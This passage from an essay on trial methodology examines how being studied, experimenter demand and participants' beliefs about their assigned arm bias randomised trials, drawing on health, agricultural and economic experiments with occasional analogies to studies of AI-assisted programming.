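Levitt and List also compared the workers' response to artificial light with their response to daylight. This is a rough test for an interaction, since the workers knew that the experimenters controlled only the artificial light. Output rose with artificial light but not with daylight. However, a one-standard-deviation increase in artificial light raised output by less than 1%, and the estimate was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

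### Nineteen studies under one label

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, searched every discipline for studies designed to measure the effect on behaviour. They found 19, all but one in the health sciences. Eight were randomised trials, and five were quasi-experiments, most of which formed their groups by a rule such as alternate recruitment days. The other six compared observed with unobserved periods or consultations. The review excluded studies in which participants also got feedback or other help, so its results concern the level of a behaviour and cannot show whether being studied alters the effect of a treatment.

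The findings vary enormously, as a selection shows.

| Behaviour | What the researchers did | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in Sweden | Interviewed people before the election instead of after it | 93% | 95% |
| Taking up bowel cancer screening within 6 weeks | Sent a questionnaire with the test kit | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| Having a prostate cancer test | Gave men an online questionnaire | 2 of 126 | 11 of 123 |
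| Using hand rub in intensive care | Announced that they would observe hand hygiene | 29% | 45% |
| Prescribing antibiotics needlessly for viral illness | Audio-taped consultations and used questionnaires | 46% | 17% |
| Estimating a baby's weight to within 10% | Let obstetricians know of a study of their accuracy | 67.9% | 68.5% |

Twelve of the 19 studies found some statistically significant effect, and five clearly found none. For the 14 with yes-or-no outcomes, McCambridge and colleagues calculated a combined odds ratio of 1.17. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. If half of a group would normally do something, an odds ratio of 1.17 means the share rises to about 54%. The five randomised trials among the 14 had a combined odds ratio of 1.06, which would raise the share to about 51.5%, and the confidence interval included no effect. The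 four observational studies had a combined odds ratio of 1.29.

Part of that difference is probably bias. In the hand-rub study, for instance, the research nurse counted 937 occasions for using hand rub when she observed covertly and 1,871 when the staff knew she was observing. The reviewers attribute this to different observation procedures, and if the nurse was observing differently, the two percentages are not quite comparable.

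The combined figure means little in any case, because about 93% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than chance. Answering a questionnaire, having an observer in the room and reading a memo about a study are different experiences, and the review found no reason to think that they all work in the same way. None of the studies was designed to test the standard explanation, which is that people guess what the researchers expect and conform to look good. Another possibility is that the prostate questionnaire made some men think about the test for the first time.

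McCambridge and colleagues therefore concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that researchers should stop using the term without qualification. They suspected that people most often used it to explain away disappointing results, such as a trial that found no effect. They proposed the broader phrase "research participation effects". A follow-up paper, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), used the phrase to connect known biases in surveys and cohort studies. It means nearly the same as Ung and colleagues' "trial engagement effect". A vague label does little harm as long as researchers name the procedure they mean. The demand that they do so seems right, because a trial's designers can act on a specific procedure, for example by dropping a questionnaire.

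How long the effects last also varies. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, patients rated the quality of care 13% higher, but ratings returned to their earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. Only two of the 19 studies found effects beyond six months, and both used repeated questionnaires and relied on self-reports. A programmer may likewise stop noticing a screen recorder after a week, though no study in the review tested anything similar.

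### The additivity assumption

People who join a trial of a treatment for heavy drinking sign a consent form and answer questions about how much they drink. Either step can prompt them to cut down before they are randomised. Conventional analysis assumes that this does not matter because any such effect changes the outcome by the same amount in both arms. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, call this the additivity assumption. It means that participation and treatment do not interact on the absolute scale.

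They consider it untenable for trials that try to change behaviour, because the research often contains the same ingredients as the treatment. Participants keep diaries, weigh themselves or wear pedometers for the researchers, and many treatments involve the same tasks. Signing a consent form resembles the declarations of commitment used in some therapies.

A trial can underestimate a treatment when taking part already prompts some people to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 heavy drinkers are ready to cut down but need a prompt. Outside the trial, none of them cut down without a leaflet, and 15 do with one. In the trial, the opening questionnaire prompts 12 of the 20 in each arm to cut down. The leaflet persuades three quarters of the remaining 8, which is 6, so 18 people cut down with the leaflet and 12 without it. The trial shows that the leaflet helps 6 people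 in 100, but outside the trial it would help 15.

A trial can also overestimate a treatment's effect if taking part in the research prepares people for the treatment. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues describe, adolescents who had completed a long questionnaire about sexual behaviour became more receptive to the intervention that followed, and this affected their later condom use. They expect overestimation mostly with new behaviours that people have not thought about much, and underestimation with old habits, such as smoking, that people have already tried to change.

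The paper's best evidence is AMADEUS-1, which concealed from all its participants that they were in a trial. It compared people who completed an assessment, people who also got feedback on it, and people who were not contacted. Relative to no contact, the assessment had very similar effects with and without feedback. An ordinary trial would have given everyone the assessment and correctly found that feedback adds almost nothing. It would not have measured what happens when a health service sends both to people who have had neither. AMADEUS-1 had no group that got feedback without an assessment, so it cannot show whether the two interact.

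The estimate of 6 in 100 for the leaflet is right for people who have filled in the questionnaire, and is wrong only when applied to people who have not. By the definitions used here, interactions between assessment and intervention therefore limit external validity, although McCambridge and colleagues write that they undermine internal validity. McCambridge and colleagues also present their paper as a source of hypotheses. They cite four reviews that together found small and inconsistent effects of assessment, from studies with substantial weaknesses, so the paper shows that additivity can fail but not how often it does.

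A change before randomisation can also be due to regression to the mean. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes a trial of longer sleep for obese adults who slept too little. Sleep and biochemical measures improved between screening and randomisation, and the investigators proposed a Hawthorne effect. But people selected because they slept badly at one measurement will, on average, sleep somewhat better at the next, whether or not anyone is studying them. The improvement is at most a shift in participants' starting level, although it may have left less room for the treatment to have an effect.

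### Experiments that randomised the research procedure

An experimenter can isolate the effect of being studied by randomly assigning the research procedure itself. Schwartz, Fischhoff and colleagues (2013), in *The Hawthorne effect and energy awareness*, did this with household electricity customers. A random sample received only five postcards, which told them and then reminded them that they were in a study of household electricity use. These households used 2.7% less electricity per month than a control group that got no postcards, and the difference disappeared once the postcards stopped.

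In the notation used here, the postcards changed s from 0 to 1 while a stayed at 0, so the experiment measured the average of Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) almost directly. The result was a modest shift in level, but for a utility company testing energy advice that might save 3%, a shift of 2.7% in the control arm would be nearly as large as the effect of interest. Whether the two effects would add up is unknown, because no household in the experiment got both advice and postcards. Advice could not produce savings that families had already made because of the postcards, such as turning off a spare refrigerator.

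*Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) describes five field studies in which researchers randomly chose which people to survey about their health or finances. They then measured whether those surveyed and those not surveyed used a related product, without relying on self-reports. One study covered home water treatment in Kenya, two covered health insurance in the Philippines, and two covered small loans in Morocco and India. Being surveyed increased water treatment and insurance take-up but had no detectable effect on borrowing.

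In one of the Philippine experiments, surveyed households were 25% more likely to buy insurance, even when the offer came several months after the interview. Jed Friedman argued in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* that this was probably not a Hawthorne effect in the usual sense. The households did not know that the study was continuing, and nobody observed them after the interview. No more than six of the hundreds of questions they answered were about insurance, so they would have struggled to guess what the researchers wanted to learn. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the interview drew attention to something people had been neglecting. Interviews may have had no effect on borrowing because people who need money are already thinking about it.

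Concealing the purpose of a study would not prevent an effect that occurs because participants pay more attention to what they are doing. The forecasts that METR required may have made some developers plan their work more carefully than usual. Guaranteeing that nobody would look at the forecasts would not have changed that.

Of these five studies, only the Kenyan one shows an interaction. It mainly tested whether cleaner water at the source reduces diarrhoea, which the researchers had to measure by asking households. Households interviewed every two weeks were much more likely to chlorinate their water than those interviewed twice a year. Zwane and colleagues found that frequent surveying also biased the estimated benefit of cleaner source water, probably because families that chlorinate their water at home gain less from a cleaner spring. The survey thus changed a support factor, in Deaton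 and Cartwright's sense, and a researcher who surveyed every family every two weeks could not have detected this.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may also guess the researcher's hypothesis and try to confirm it, which economists call experimenter demand. This threatens comparisons between arms more than a general wish to look good does, because the hypothesis is usually that the arms will differ. Someone who thinks the study is meant to show that a tool works will try harder with the tool, or less hard without it.

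Researchers cannot see what participants have guessed about a study's purpose, so de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately told participants what to expect. They told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to work more than usual, and told others that they expected people to work less. If ordinary hints about a study's purpose are weaker than these statements, the amount people would work if they were not influenced by what they think researchers expect must lie between the results for the two groups.

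"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, including choices about risk, games of trust and giving, and a test of effort. Some participants were told that the researchers expected them to do more than normal, and others that the researchers expected them to do less. On average the two groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations. The gap was close to zero for effort without performance pay and reached 0.29 for people deciding how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money. In most tasks it was not statistically significant. When participants were instead told that they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing more or less than normal, the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, and it reached 1.06 in the most responsive task.

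The results above concern levels, but the effort task also gives evidence on interaction. It measured how much more people work when they are paid for performance. Demand distorts that comparison most if it raises effort in the paid group and lowers it in the unpaid group, so the method combines the extremes from both groups. With the weaker statements, the width of the range of possible effects was only about 11% of the estimated effect of pay. With the stronger statements, the range was wider but still excluded zero. The method therefore provides the value of d for the earlier bound on the interaction, but only for one source of bias.

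The result depends on the assumption that people comply with the researcher's wishes rather than defying them, and de Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in average behaviour. The result is harder to apply elsewhere because their participants were strangers doing short online tasks, with little reason to care what an economist hoped to find. A programmer who likes the researchers, or who has told her colleagues that AI is useless, has more reason to care how a study turns out.

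A difference that looks small in standard deviations can still be large relative to the effect being measured, as a World Bank blog post on the paper points out. Programming jobs vary widely in length. If the standard deviation is 8 hours and AI saves 2 hours on average, 0.13 standard deviations is about an hour, or half the time AI saves.

### Patients inside and outside trials

A seemingly simpler test in medicine is to compare trial participants with similar patients treated outside the trial. Even if both groups get the same treatment, the difference in their outcomes combines the effect of taking part with any existing differences between patients who enrolled and those who did not.

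A study of tuberculosis patients in the review by McCambridge and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of enrolment. The clinic recruited patients for a trial until it reached a monthly quota, and those who came later that month got the usual care without knowing about the study. After six months, 30% of the 46 patients in the trial's usual-care arm were still in treatment, compared with 21% of the 85 outside it. At twelve months the figures were 20% and 19%. The quota made it fairly arbitrary who was offered a place. However, the trial group contained only patients who had consented, while the outside group included some who would have refused, and people who refuse trials may also be more likely to abandon treatment. With so few patients, chance could also explain the six-month gap, and if enrolment did improve retention, the improvement was temporary.

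Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, reviewed 15 later measurements of the effect in general practice, outpatient clinics and healthy people. Three compared people in a trial with people outside it on flu vaccination among students, the choice of antibiotics and flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Combined with a fourth study, of people who did or did not agree to be filmed, they gave an odds ratio of 1.19 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.44). This interval is compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. The review includes selection among the four components of the Hawthorne effect, so its estimates do not separate the effect of taking part from differences between people who agree to take part and people who do not.

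The reviewers began their search after a puzzling result in their own trial, which tested whether posters and pamphlets in French waiting rooms increased flu vaccination among 10,597 patients. The arms did not differ, but vaccination rose by about 3% in both compared with the previous year, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. Taking part may have made doctors more attentive to vaccination, and practices that agree to join such a trial may already be keener on it. The lack of a difference between the arms could mean that participation shifted both equally. It could also reflect the ceiling that McCambridge and colleagues describe, if the doctors had already persuaded everyone whom a poster might have persuaded.

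To find out whether enrolment changes the effect of a treatment, a researcher would have to compare patients inside and outside the trial, among both the treated and the untreated, and see whether the difference is the same in both groups. Comparing only untreated patients cannot settle the question.

### Are the effects small?

Better studies have strengthened the case that all these effects are small. Berkhout and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.41 across their 15 studies, but it was 1.79 in the seven they rated as weak evidence and 1.04 in the other eight, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect). The randomised trials in the earlier review had given an odds ratio of 1.06, and the typical experimenter demand effect is 0.13 standard deviations.

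Even a small effect of being studied matters when the treatment's effect is also small. McCambridge and colleagues make this point about brief advice on drinking, where answering the researchers' questions changes behaviour a little and the advice does not change it much more. A trial that finds AI halves the time a job takes is less vulnerable to this problem than one that finds a 5% saving.

A more serious objection is that the interaction depends on how enrolment changes behaviour in both arms, but nearly all the evidence concerns people who got no treatment, such as the households with postcards. Even if enrolment hardly changed their behaviour, it may have changed treated people's behaviour more. Ruby's lapses into social media happened while the AI was working on a prompt, so a study of how screen recording affects programmers without AI would have missed them. Only three of the experiments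 described here provide direct evidence on an interaction, and their results differ. A long questionnaire made adolescents more receptive to an intervention on sexual behaviour, and frequent surveys distorted the estimated benefit of cleaner water in Kenya, but experimenter demand barely changed the estimated effect of performance pay.

Few studies have examined how being studied affects skilled work. Obstetricians who knew that researchers were checking their estimates of babies' weights were no more accurate. In a randomised trial of 465 academic peer reviewers, those who knew that they were in a study wrote reviews of the same quality as those who did not. Hand hygiene and prescribing, by contrast, changed a good deal. Being studied may affect people's effort more than their ability, though this is a guess from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. If it is right, enrolment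 should affect how long programmers take, which depends partly on how steadily they work, more than whether they can solve a problem at all.

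## How people react to the arm they are assigned

The households that received postcards about an electricity study knew only that somebody was studying them. In most trials outside medicine, participants also learn which arm they are in, as METR's developers did for each task. A general wish to impress the researchers may cancel out when we compare the arms, but reactions to the assignment do not, because people in each arm are reacting to a different assignment.

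### Belief as a third argument

The notation becomes Y(s,a,b), where b is the probability that a person gives to being treated. This probability is 1 for someone sure they are being treated and 0 for someone sure they are not. A patient who knows that half the participants get a real pill, but cannot tell whether theirs is real, has b = ½.

In an open trial, participants know their arm, so the arms differ in both treatment and belief. The treated arm shows Y(1,1,1) and the control arm shows Y(1,0,0). A blinded trial hides the assignment from participants, and a double-blind trial also hides it from the staff who deal with them. If half the participants get the treatment, a blinded trial compares Y(1,1,½) with Y(1,0,½). Belief is then the same in both arms, so only the treatment can cause a systematic difference between them.

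The average difference in an open trial is a sum of two effects:

E[Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,0)] = E[Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,1)] + E[Y(1,0,1) − Y(1,0,0)]

E[Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,1)] is the effect of the treatment on people who are sure they are receiving it. E[Y(1,0,1) − Y(1,0,0)] is the effect of being sure of receiving the treatment on people who are not receiving it. An open trial can estimate the sum of these effects but cannot separate them, because both depend on Y(1,0,1), the outcome of someone who wrongly believes they are being treated, and an open trial has no such participants.

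In an open trial, randomisation still identifies the total effect of assignment (the intention-to-treat effect), which includes the effect of being told one's arm. If people in the control arm are disappointed and this changes their outcomes, the change is a consequence of assignment and belongs in the estimate. *An Introduction to the “Handbook of Field Experiments”* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2016) gives the standard interpretation that, after random assignment, any difference between the groups "reflects the impact of the treatment". That is right if "the treatment" means assignment and everything that results from it. Anyone who wants the effect of the pill, the seed or the software alone must also assume that being told one's arm does not itself affect the outcome, which is a case of the exclusion restriction.

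Blinding does not always keep b equal, either. Arandjelović (2012) points out in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* that nobody can ensure perfect blinding or verify it afterwards. Researchers usually ask participants at the end which arm they think they were in, but by then the answer may depend on how well they did. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking*, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues found markedly larger treatment effects among participants in a manual therapy trial who were not effectively blinded. They caution that people in the placebo group may have judged their assignment by whether the therapy had helped them, in which case their belief would be a result of the outcome as well as a cause of it.

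### Which way each reaction moves the estimate

Suppose that a higher outcome is better and that the treatment helps. The table compares the open trial's estimate with the effect of the treatment alone.

| Reaction | Who changes | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| John Henry effect | Controls try harder | Too small |
| Resentful demoralisation | Controls try less | Too large |
| Expecting the treatment to help | Treated people do better | Too large |
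| Expecting side effects | Treated people do worse | Too small |
| Effort that the treatment makes more worthwhile | Treated people add effort | Too large |
| Effort that the treatment replaces | Treated people relax | Too small |

The John Henry effect, named after the railway worker in American legend who raced a steam drill, is extra effort by people in the control arm because they know they were not given the treatment. The programmer would show it if she worked harder without AI to prove a point. Resentful demoralisation is the opposite response, in which people in the control arm lose heart and try less. If people who miss out on a cash transfer stop looking for work for this reason, the transfer will appear to have produced a gain in employment that it did not. Both responses can occur in the same control arm, and they may cancel out in the average.

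An expectancy effect is a change in the outcome caused by what a person believes the treatment will do. *Testing for Placebo Effects Using Data from Blinded, Randomized Controlled Trials* (Malani, 2004) describes the medical theory behind it, in which patients' health improves both when they believe more strongly that they are getting a treatment and when they believe more strongly that it works. b measures only the first belief. A developer who is allowed to use AI has b = 1 whether she expects it to save or waste her time.

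Doctors disagree about how strong placebo effects are. In Project Syndicate's *The Placebo Myth*, one of the two researchers who reviewed 130 placebo studies recalls that they initially believed in powerful clinical effects and were surprised by the data. A reader's comment on *Why I don't believe in the placebo effect* quotes a placebo review with a more qualified conclusion, that there is an effect on what patients report, especially pain. Even for pain, some good trials reported large effects and similar ones reported almost none. Expectancy may therefore matter more in trials that rely on what patients report than in trials that measure something like time or weight.

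The reactions in the last two rows of the table can occur without any emotion. A farmer who receives better seed may sensibly plant it on better land, because the land will now yield more. A farmer who hears that a variety resists drought may check the plants less often.

Economists have written about these problems for years but seldom discuss them when reporting their own trials. *Generalization in the Tropics* (Peters, Langbein and Roberts, 2017) reviews all 54 randomised policy evaluations from developing countries that eight leading economics journals published between 2009 and 2014. Of these papers, 96% generalised beyond the people studied, but most did not discuss the hazards of doing so. The review includes Hawthorne and John Henry effects among those hazards.

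### Cowpea seed in Tanzania

*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) reports an open trial and a double-blind trial of the same cowpea seed, run side by side. In early 2011 the researchers randomly divided 583 farming households in Mikese, in central Tanzania, into four groups. In the open trial, one group received a modern variety and the other a traditional one, and both knew which they had. In the double-blind trial, the other two groups received the same varieties in closed paper bags from staff who did not know the contents. The staff told these farmers that the seed could be of either type and that the modern type had proved more productive in trials.

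The modern seed came dusted with a purple fungicide and insecticide, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed in the blind trial as well to make the two varieties look identical. Of the farmers in the blind trial, 96% said they did not know which variety they had received. All participants had to plant all their seed on a single plot and store the harvest in a special bag until somebody came to weigh it.

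| Seed | What the farmer knew | Average harvest | Households measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | It was modern | 9.87 kg | 77 |
| Traditional | It was traditional | 7.24 kg | 84 |
| Modern | It could be either | 9.91 kg | 83 |
| Traditional | It could be either | 9.40 kg | 79 |

In the open trial, farmers with modern seed harvested 2.6 kg (36%) more than farmers with traditional seed. (Bulte and colleagues give 27%, which is the gap as a share of the larger harvest.) In the blind trial, the gap was only 0.5 kg and could easily have been chance. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested less than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Bulte and colleagues concluded that effort, not the modern seed, explained the whole effect in the open trial.

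Bulte and colleagues then looked for differences in effort. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed put it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres against 349 in the blind trial, so their plants were more crowded. Of the farmers who knew they had modern seed, 67% chose good soil, against 47 or 48% in the other groups. Household labour hardly differed. Adjusting for plot size, soil, labour, weeding and the use of fertiliser or pesticide barely reduced the gap between informed and uninformed growers of traditional seed. They attribute the remaining gap to choices that a survey does not capture, such as the timing of the work or the use of hired rather than household labour.

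The harvests cannot show whether the informed controls were demoralised or acting sensibly. All participants had heard that the modern variety was high-yielding, so a household that knew it had the old seed had good reason to save its best efforts for its other plots and crops.

The model behind the study also shows what each trial can be expected to measure. It gives the harvest as

α + a·Θ_T + e(b)·Θ_B + a·e(b)·Θ_I

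plus an error, where a is 1 for modern seed and e(b) is effort, which runs from 0 for farmers sure of having traditional seed to 1 for farmers sure of having modern seed. Θ_T is the effect of the seed alone, Θ_B the effect of effort alone, and Θ_I the extra harvest when better seed meets more effort. The open trial measures Θ_T + Θ_B + Θ_I. The blind trial measures Θ_T + e(½)·Θ_I, because effort is the same in both of its arms. Bulte and colleagues regard Θ_T + Θ_I as the true impact, since neither part is available without the seed. If all the effects are positive, the open trial overstates this impact and the blind trial understates it, so the truth would lie between 0.5 and 2.6 kg.

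The data fit the claim that effort produced the whole gain in the open trial, but they also fit the claim that the seed had the same effect in both trials. From the published means and standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the seed's effect in the blind trial runs from about −2.4 to +3.4 kg, which includes the 2.6 kg found in the open trial. The two trials' estimates differ by 2.1 kg, with a standard error of about 2.0 kg. The comparison between the two groups with traditional seed gives stronger evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.06.

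The researchers had no final harvest weight for 260 of the 583 households, or 45%. Most of these had never planted the seed, perhaps because it arrived just before the season, after they had made other plans for their land. The losses were similar across the four groups. When Bulte and colleagues counted a harvest of zero for everyone who did not plant or did not harvest, the gap between the two groups with traditional seed fell to 17% and was no longer statistically significant. The results were different for harvest per square metre, which they could calculate for only 218 households. On this measure, modern seed did better in both trials, though not significantly in either, and farmers who knew they had traditional seed did no worse than those who did not know. The researchers prefer total harvest because plot size is itself one of the farmers' responses.

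The purple powder also complicates the result. The group that knew it had traditional seed was the only one whose seed did not need dusting, and the only one that did badly. Bulte and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if the powder did not affect productivity. They argue that it protects seed in storage, that they picked out undamaged seed by hand, and that farmers planted it soon afterwards. But fungicides and insecticides on seed can also protect young plants in the ground. If the powder did so, it would account for part of the supposed effort effect.

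*Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) cited the study as evidence of significant placebo effects in farming, without discussing these problems. Bulte and colleagues themselves called for larger samples, less attrition and a treatment that works, since theirs seemed to do almost nothing. Miehe, Van Campenhout and colleagues explore a related idea in an experiment with maize farmers in eastern Uganda, but they do not repeat the comparison of open and blind trials. Their premise is that farmers may underestimate how much fertiliser, weeding and careful planting improved seed needs, get poor harvests and stop using the seed. If so, farmers who believe their seed is better could put less effort into growing it, contrary to what Bulte and colleagues assumed.

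### Changing the odds of treatment

Researchers cannot separate Θ_B from Θ_I using the four groups in Tanzania. They would need farmers who have one seed but are confident they have the other, which would require lying to them. A more honest method is to vary the true odds of treatment and tell participants their odds.

In *Identifying Placebo Effects with Data from Clinical Trials*, Malani (2006) proposed comparing the treated arms of two blinded trials that differ in the probability of treatment. All these patients get the real drug, so if those in the trial with the higher probability do better, a likely reason is their greater confidence that they are being treated. Malani found such effects in trials of drugs for ulcers and high cholesterol. A post on a Harvard blog, *Placebo effects and the probability of assignment to active treatment*, mentions that control patients in high-probability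 trials also report more side effects. Some of the effect on outcomes may come from behaviour, since an optimistic ulcer patient might eat less spicy food and an optimistic cholesterol patient might exercise more.

Chassang and colleagues extended the idea to what they call a two-by-two blind trial. Researchers first randomly assign participants to a group with a low or high probability of treatment and tell them which group they are in. They then run an ordinary blinded trial within each group.

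The authors imagine an antidepressant that works by relieving social anxiety, so it mainly helps people who go out and meet others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all patients with a one-in-four chance of getting the drug stay at home and all those with a three-in-four chance go out. The table gives their average improvement in points.

| Chance of getting the drug | Placebo | Drug | Difference |
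|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 75% | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The effect of the drug alone is E[Y(1,1,¼) − Y(1,0,¼)], or 1 point. The effect of going out, even on a placebo, is E[Y(1,0,¾) − Y(1,0,¼)], or 2 points. The interaction is 3 points, because the drug's effect is that much larger among people who go out. Malani's comparison of the treated arms gives 10 − 5 = 5 points, the sum of the 2 points from going out alone and the 3 points from the interaction.

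A conventional blind trial with even odds of getting the drug, in which half the patients go out, would measure a benefit of 2.5 points. An open trial, in which patients know whether they are getting the drug, would measure 6 points if those getting it all went out and the rest all stayed at home. The drug's benefit to a patient who goes out either way is 4 points, so the blind trial understates the benefit to such patients and the open trial overstates it.

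No one had run a two-by-two trial when Chassang and colleagues wrote, so they pooled individual data from six existing antidepressant trials, in which the probability of treatment ranged from 50% to 70%. Fewer patients dropped out of the trials with a higher probability of treatment. Within each trial, patients on the drug and on the placebo dropped out at similar rates, which suggests that dropout depended on the probability of treatment rather than on the drug itself. For paroxetine, neither the drug alone nor behaviour alone had a detectable effect, but their interaction improved depression scores by 3.4 points (standard error 1.6). Imipramine, an older drug, had an effect of its own, and a higher probability of treatment improved scores by 5.1 points without the drug, but the two did not interact.

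The authors admit that these results are fragile. Only one paroxetine trial had even odds and only one imipramine trial had high odds, so anything unusual about the patients in either trial would look like an effect of belief. The result that paroxetine works only through an interaction deserves particular caution.

The method also requires participants to remain unsure of their arm, but people know whether they have a chatbot. *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (2016) offers a variant that also applies to open trials. Researchers randomise the treatment and, separately, messages that encourage participants to want to improve. Because the messages shift motivation in both arms independently of treatment, researchers can estimate how motivation affects the outcome, provided the messages affect it in no other way. In *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro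 I Miquel and Snowberg, 2012), participants can instead improve their own odds of treatment by giving something up, which reveals who values it most and is therefore likely to put in effort. Bulte and colleagues object that such trials need large samples.

### Soil tests in India

So far b has measured only whether people think they are treated. People may also care how their assignment was decided. Hnilo's January 2026 working paper, *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, tests whether the method of random assignment itself matters.

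Hnilo describes each participant by an "awareness state" with three components: whether they know they are in a study, whether they know their own group and that there are others, and whether they understand how the assignment was made. Awareness of the study corresponds to the Hawthorne effect, and awareness of one's group to the John Henry effect. The three components and treatment are each either on or off, so every person has sixteen potential outcomes. An ordinary trial changes several of these four factors at once.

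The experiment took place in 2025 in 108 villages in Raichur, a district in the Indian state of Karnataka, with 1,667 farmers. The treatment was a test of the farmer's soil with recommendations on fertiliser, plus a subsidy for buying farm inputs. Hnilo randomly assigned villages to four conditions:

- Public lottery (39 villages): farmers drew balls from a closed bag in front of their neighbours, and a green ball meant a soil test.
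- Computerised assignment (39 villages): a member of staff read out the names and explained that a computer in the office had drawn them.
- Pure treatment (15 villages): every participating farmer got a test.
- Pure control (15 villages): farmers answered the surveys and heard nothing about the programme.

In lottery and computer villages, slightly more than a third of the farmers were selected, and everyone heard which farmers had been chosen. The two kinds of village differed only in how easily farmers could see that the draw was random. An earlier design on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, would also have varied the share of farmers treated and whether a local or an outside organisation introduced the programme.

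Hnilo also separated the announcement of assignments from the delivery of the treatment. Farmers learned their assignment in April, answered a survey in May and June, and received the soil test results and subsidies only in the second half of June. A final survey followed in July. Farmers who expect a soil test may change their plans before it arrives, but they should do so equally in lottery and computer villages. A difference between the two in the May and June survey therefore suggests an effect of the assignment method.

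After delivery, the estimated treatment effects were negative in the lottery villages and absent in the computer villages. Comparisons with the pure treatment and pure control villages suggest that the negative estimates arose because the controls changed their behaviour, rather than because soil tests put farmers off improving their practices. Treated farmers behaved much like those in the pure treatment villages at every stage, whichever way they had been chosen. But before any test results arrived, controls in lottery villages had already changed their farm practices, inputs and finances relative to farmers in the pure control villages. At this stage, controls in computer villages farmed much like the pure controls, although they had begun to credit more of their success to their own effort.

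This resembles a John Henry effect, since the people who missed out became more active and made the treatment look less effective. Hnilo does not claim to know the mechanism, but mentions perceived fairness, beliefs about one's own ability, and whether people attribute what happens to them to luck. The stronger reaction to a visible draw is surprising, since nobody can suspect favouritism. Perhaps drawing the wrong ball in front of the whole village is harder to forget than not hearing one's name.

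Several things could weaken the result. The lottery and computer villages differed in many characteristics at the outset, though Hnilo adjusts for these differences. By the middle survey, 26% of farmers had dropped out in lottery villages and 20% in computer villages, so some of the apparent change among controls could reflect which farmers stayed. The comparison with pure control villages is also harder to interpret after delivery, because everyone in the other villages received information about average local soil quality. This does not affect the evidence from before delivery. Hnilo planned another survey for November 2025 to see whether the effects last, and an analysis of satellite images, which would show how farmers farmed without asking them about it.

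The findings are mildly reassuring for most trials, because people in this experiment reacted less to computerised randomisation than to a public lottery. Of the 5,060 registered trials that Hnilo examined, 81% used computerised randomisation and 6% used a public lottery.

The paper also offers tests of whether awareness and treatment are separable, meaning that awareness changes the outcome by the same amount with and without treatment. This is the additivity assumption applied to awareness. The most direct test subtracts the lottery's effect on controls from its effect on treated farmers. The difference should be zero if awareness and treatment are separable.

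Hnilo also derives two inequalities that separability implies under further assumptions. The first requires treated farmers in lottery villages to do at least as well as controls in computer villages, assuming that neither the treatment nor a better understanding of the draw does harm. The second requires treated farmers in computer villages to do at least as well as controls in lottery villages, assuming that the treatment helps at least as much as that understanding. A clear violation shows that separability fails, and the size of the statistic limits how large the interaction can be. Satisfying the inequalities is only weak evidence that separability holds.

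Hnilo reports that the treatment effect is separable in this setting, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Suppose, roughly as Hnilo describes, that treated farmers score 0 on an index of good practice in both kinds of village, while controls score 0 in computer villages and 0.3 in lottery villages. The treatment effect is then 0 with the computer and −0.3 with the lottery, so awareness and treatment interact. One of the test's two inequalities still holds, because treated lottery farmers do exactly as well as computer controls. The other fails by 0.3, but noisy data might not show the failure. The finding that controls reacted and treated farmers did not is therefore better evidence on separability than a passed test.

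### Is belief part of the treatment?

The argument for removing the effect of belief is that people should not credit a treatment with gains they could get without it. In the antidepressant example, patients gain 2 points from going out, which a doctor could recommend without prescribing anything. Effort also takes resources that the outcome may not account for. The Tanzanian farmers who gave modern seed their best soil could not use that soil for another crop, so their cowpea harvest would overstate what the household gained. A mistaken belief may also not last. Of the farmers who received modern seed, 58% said the harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expect that these farmers would put less into the same seed another time.

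People outside trials, however, generally know what they are taking or using. A patient with a prescription is certain of getting the drug (b = 1), and people rarely face even odds (b = ½) in ordinary life. Blinding therefore prevents people from adapting to a treatment as they normally would, and Bulte and colleagues concede that policymakers may have little use for the result. Malani (2008) adds that expectations also act through hormonal and neural changes, which a patient taking a drug in the ordinary way cannot easily avoid.

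Both sides can accept that an interaction between belief and the treatment counts in the treatment's favour, because it requires the treatment. They disagree about the benefit that belief brings on its own. For treated people, that benefit is part of what they will get if the belief would be present in ordinary use and would survive experience. It is not if they hold the belief only because a researcher praised the seed, or because a trial raised their expectations of an AI tool.

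The reactions of controls are much harder to defend as part of the treatment. Most people who go without something in ordinary life also have b = 0, but they have not just lost a draw for it or been told that a neighbour was luckier. A farmer in one of Hnilo's pure control villages is closer to that situation than a farmer who has lost the draw. Similarly, a programmer who has never tried AI is closer to that situation than one who has to switch AI off because a computer selected that job to be done without AI.

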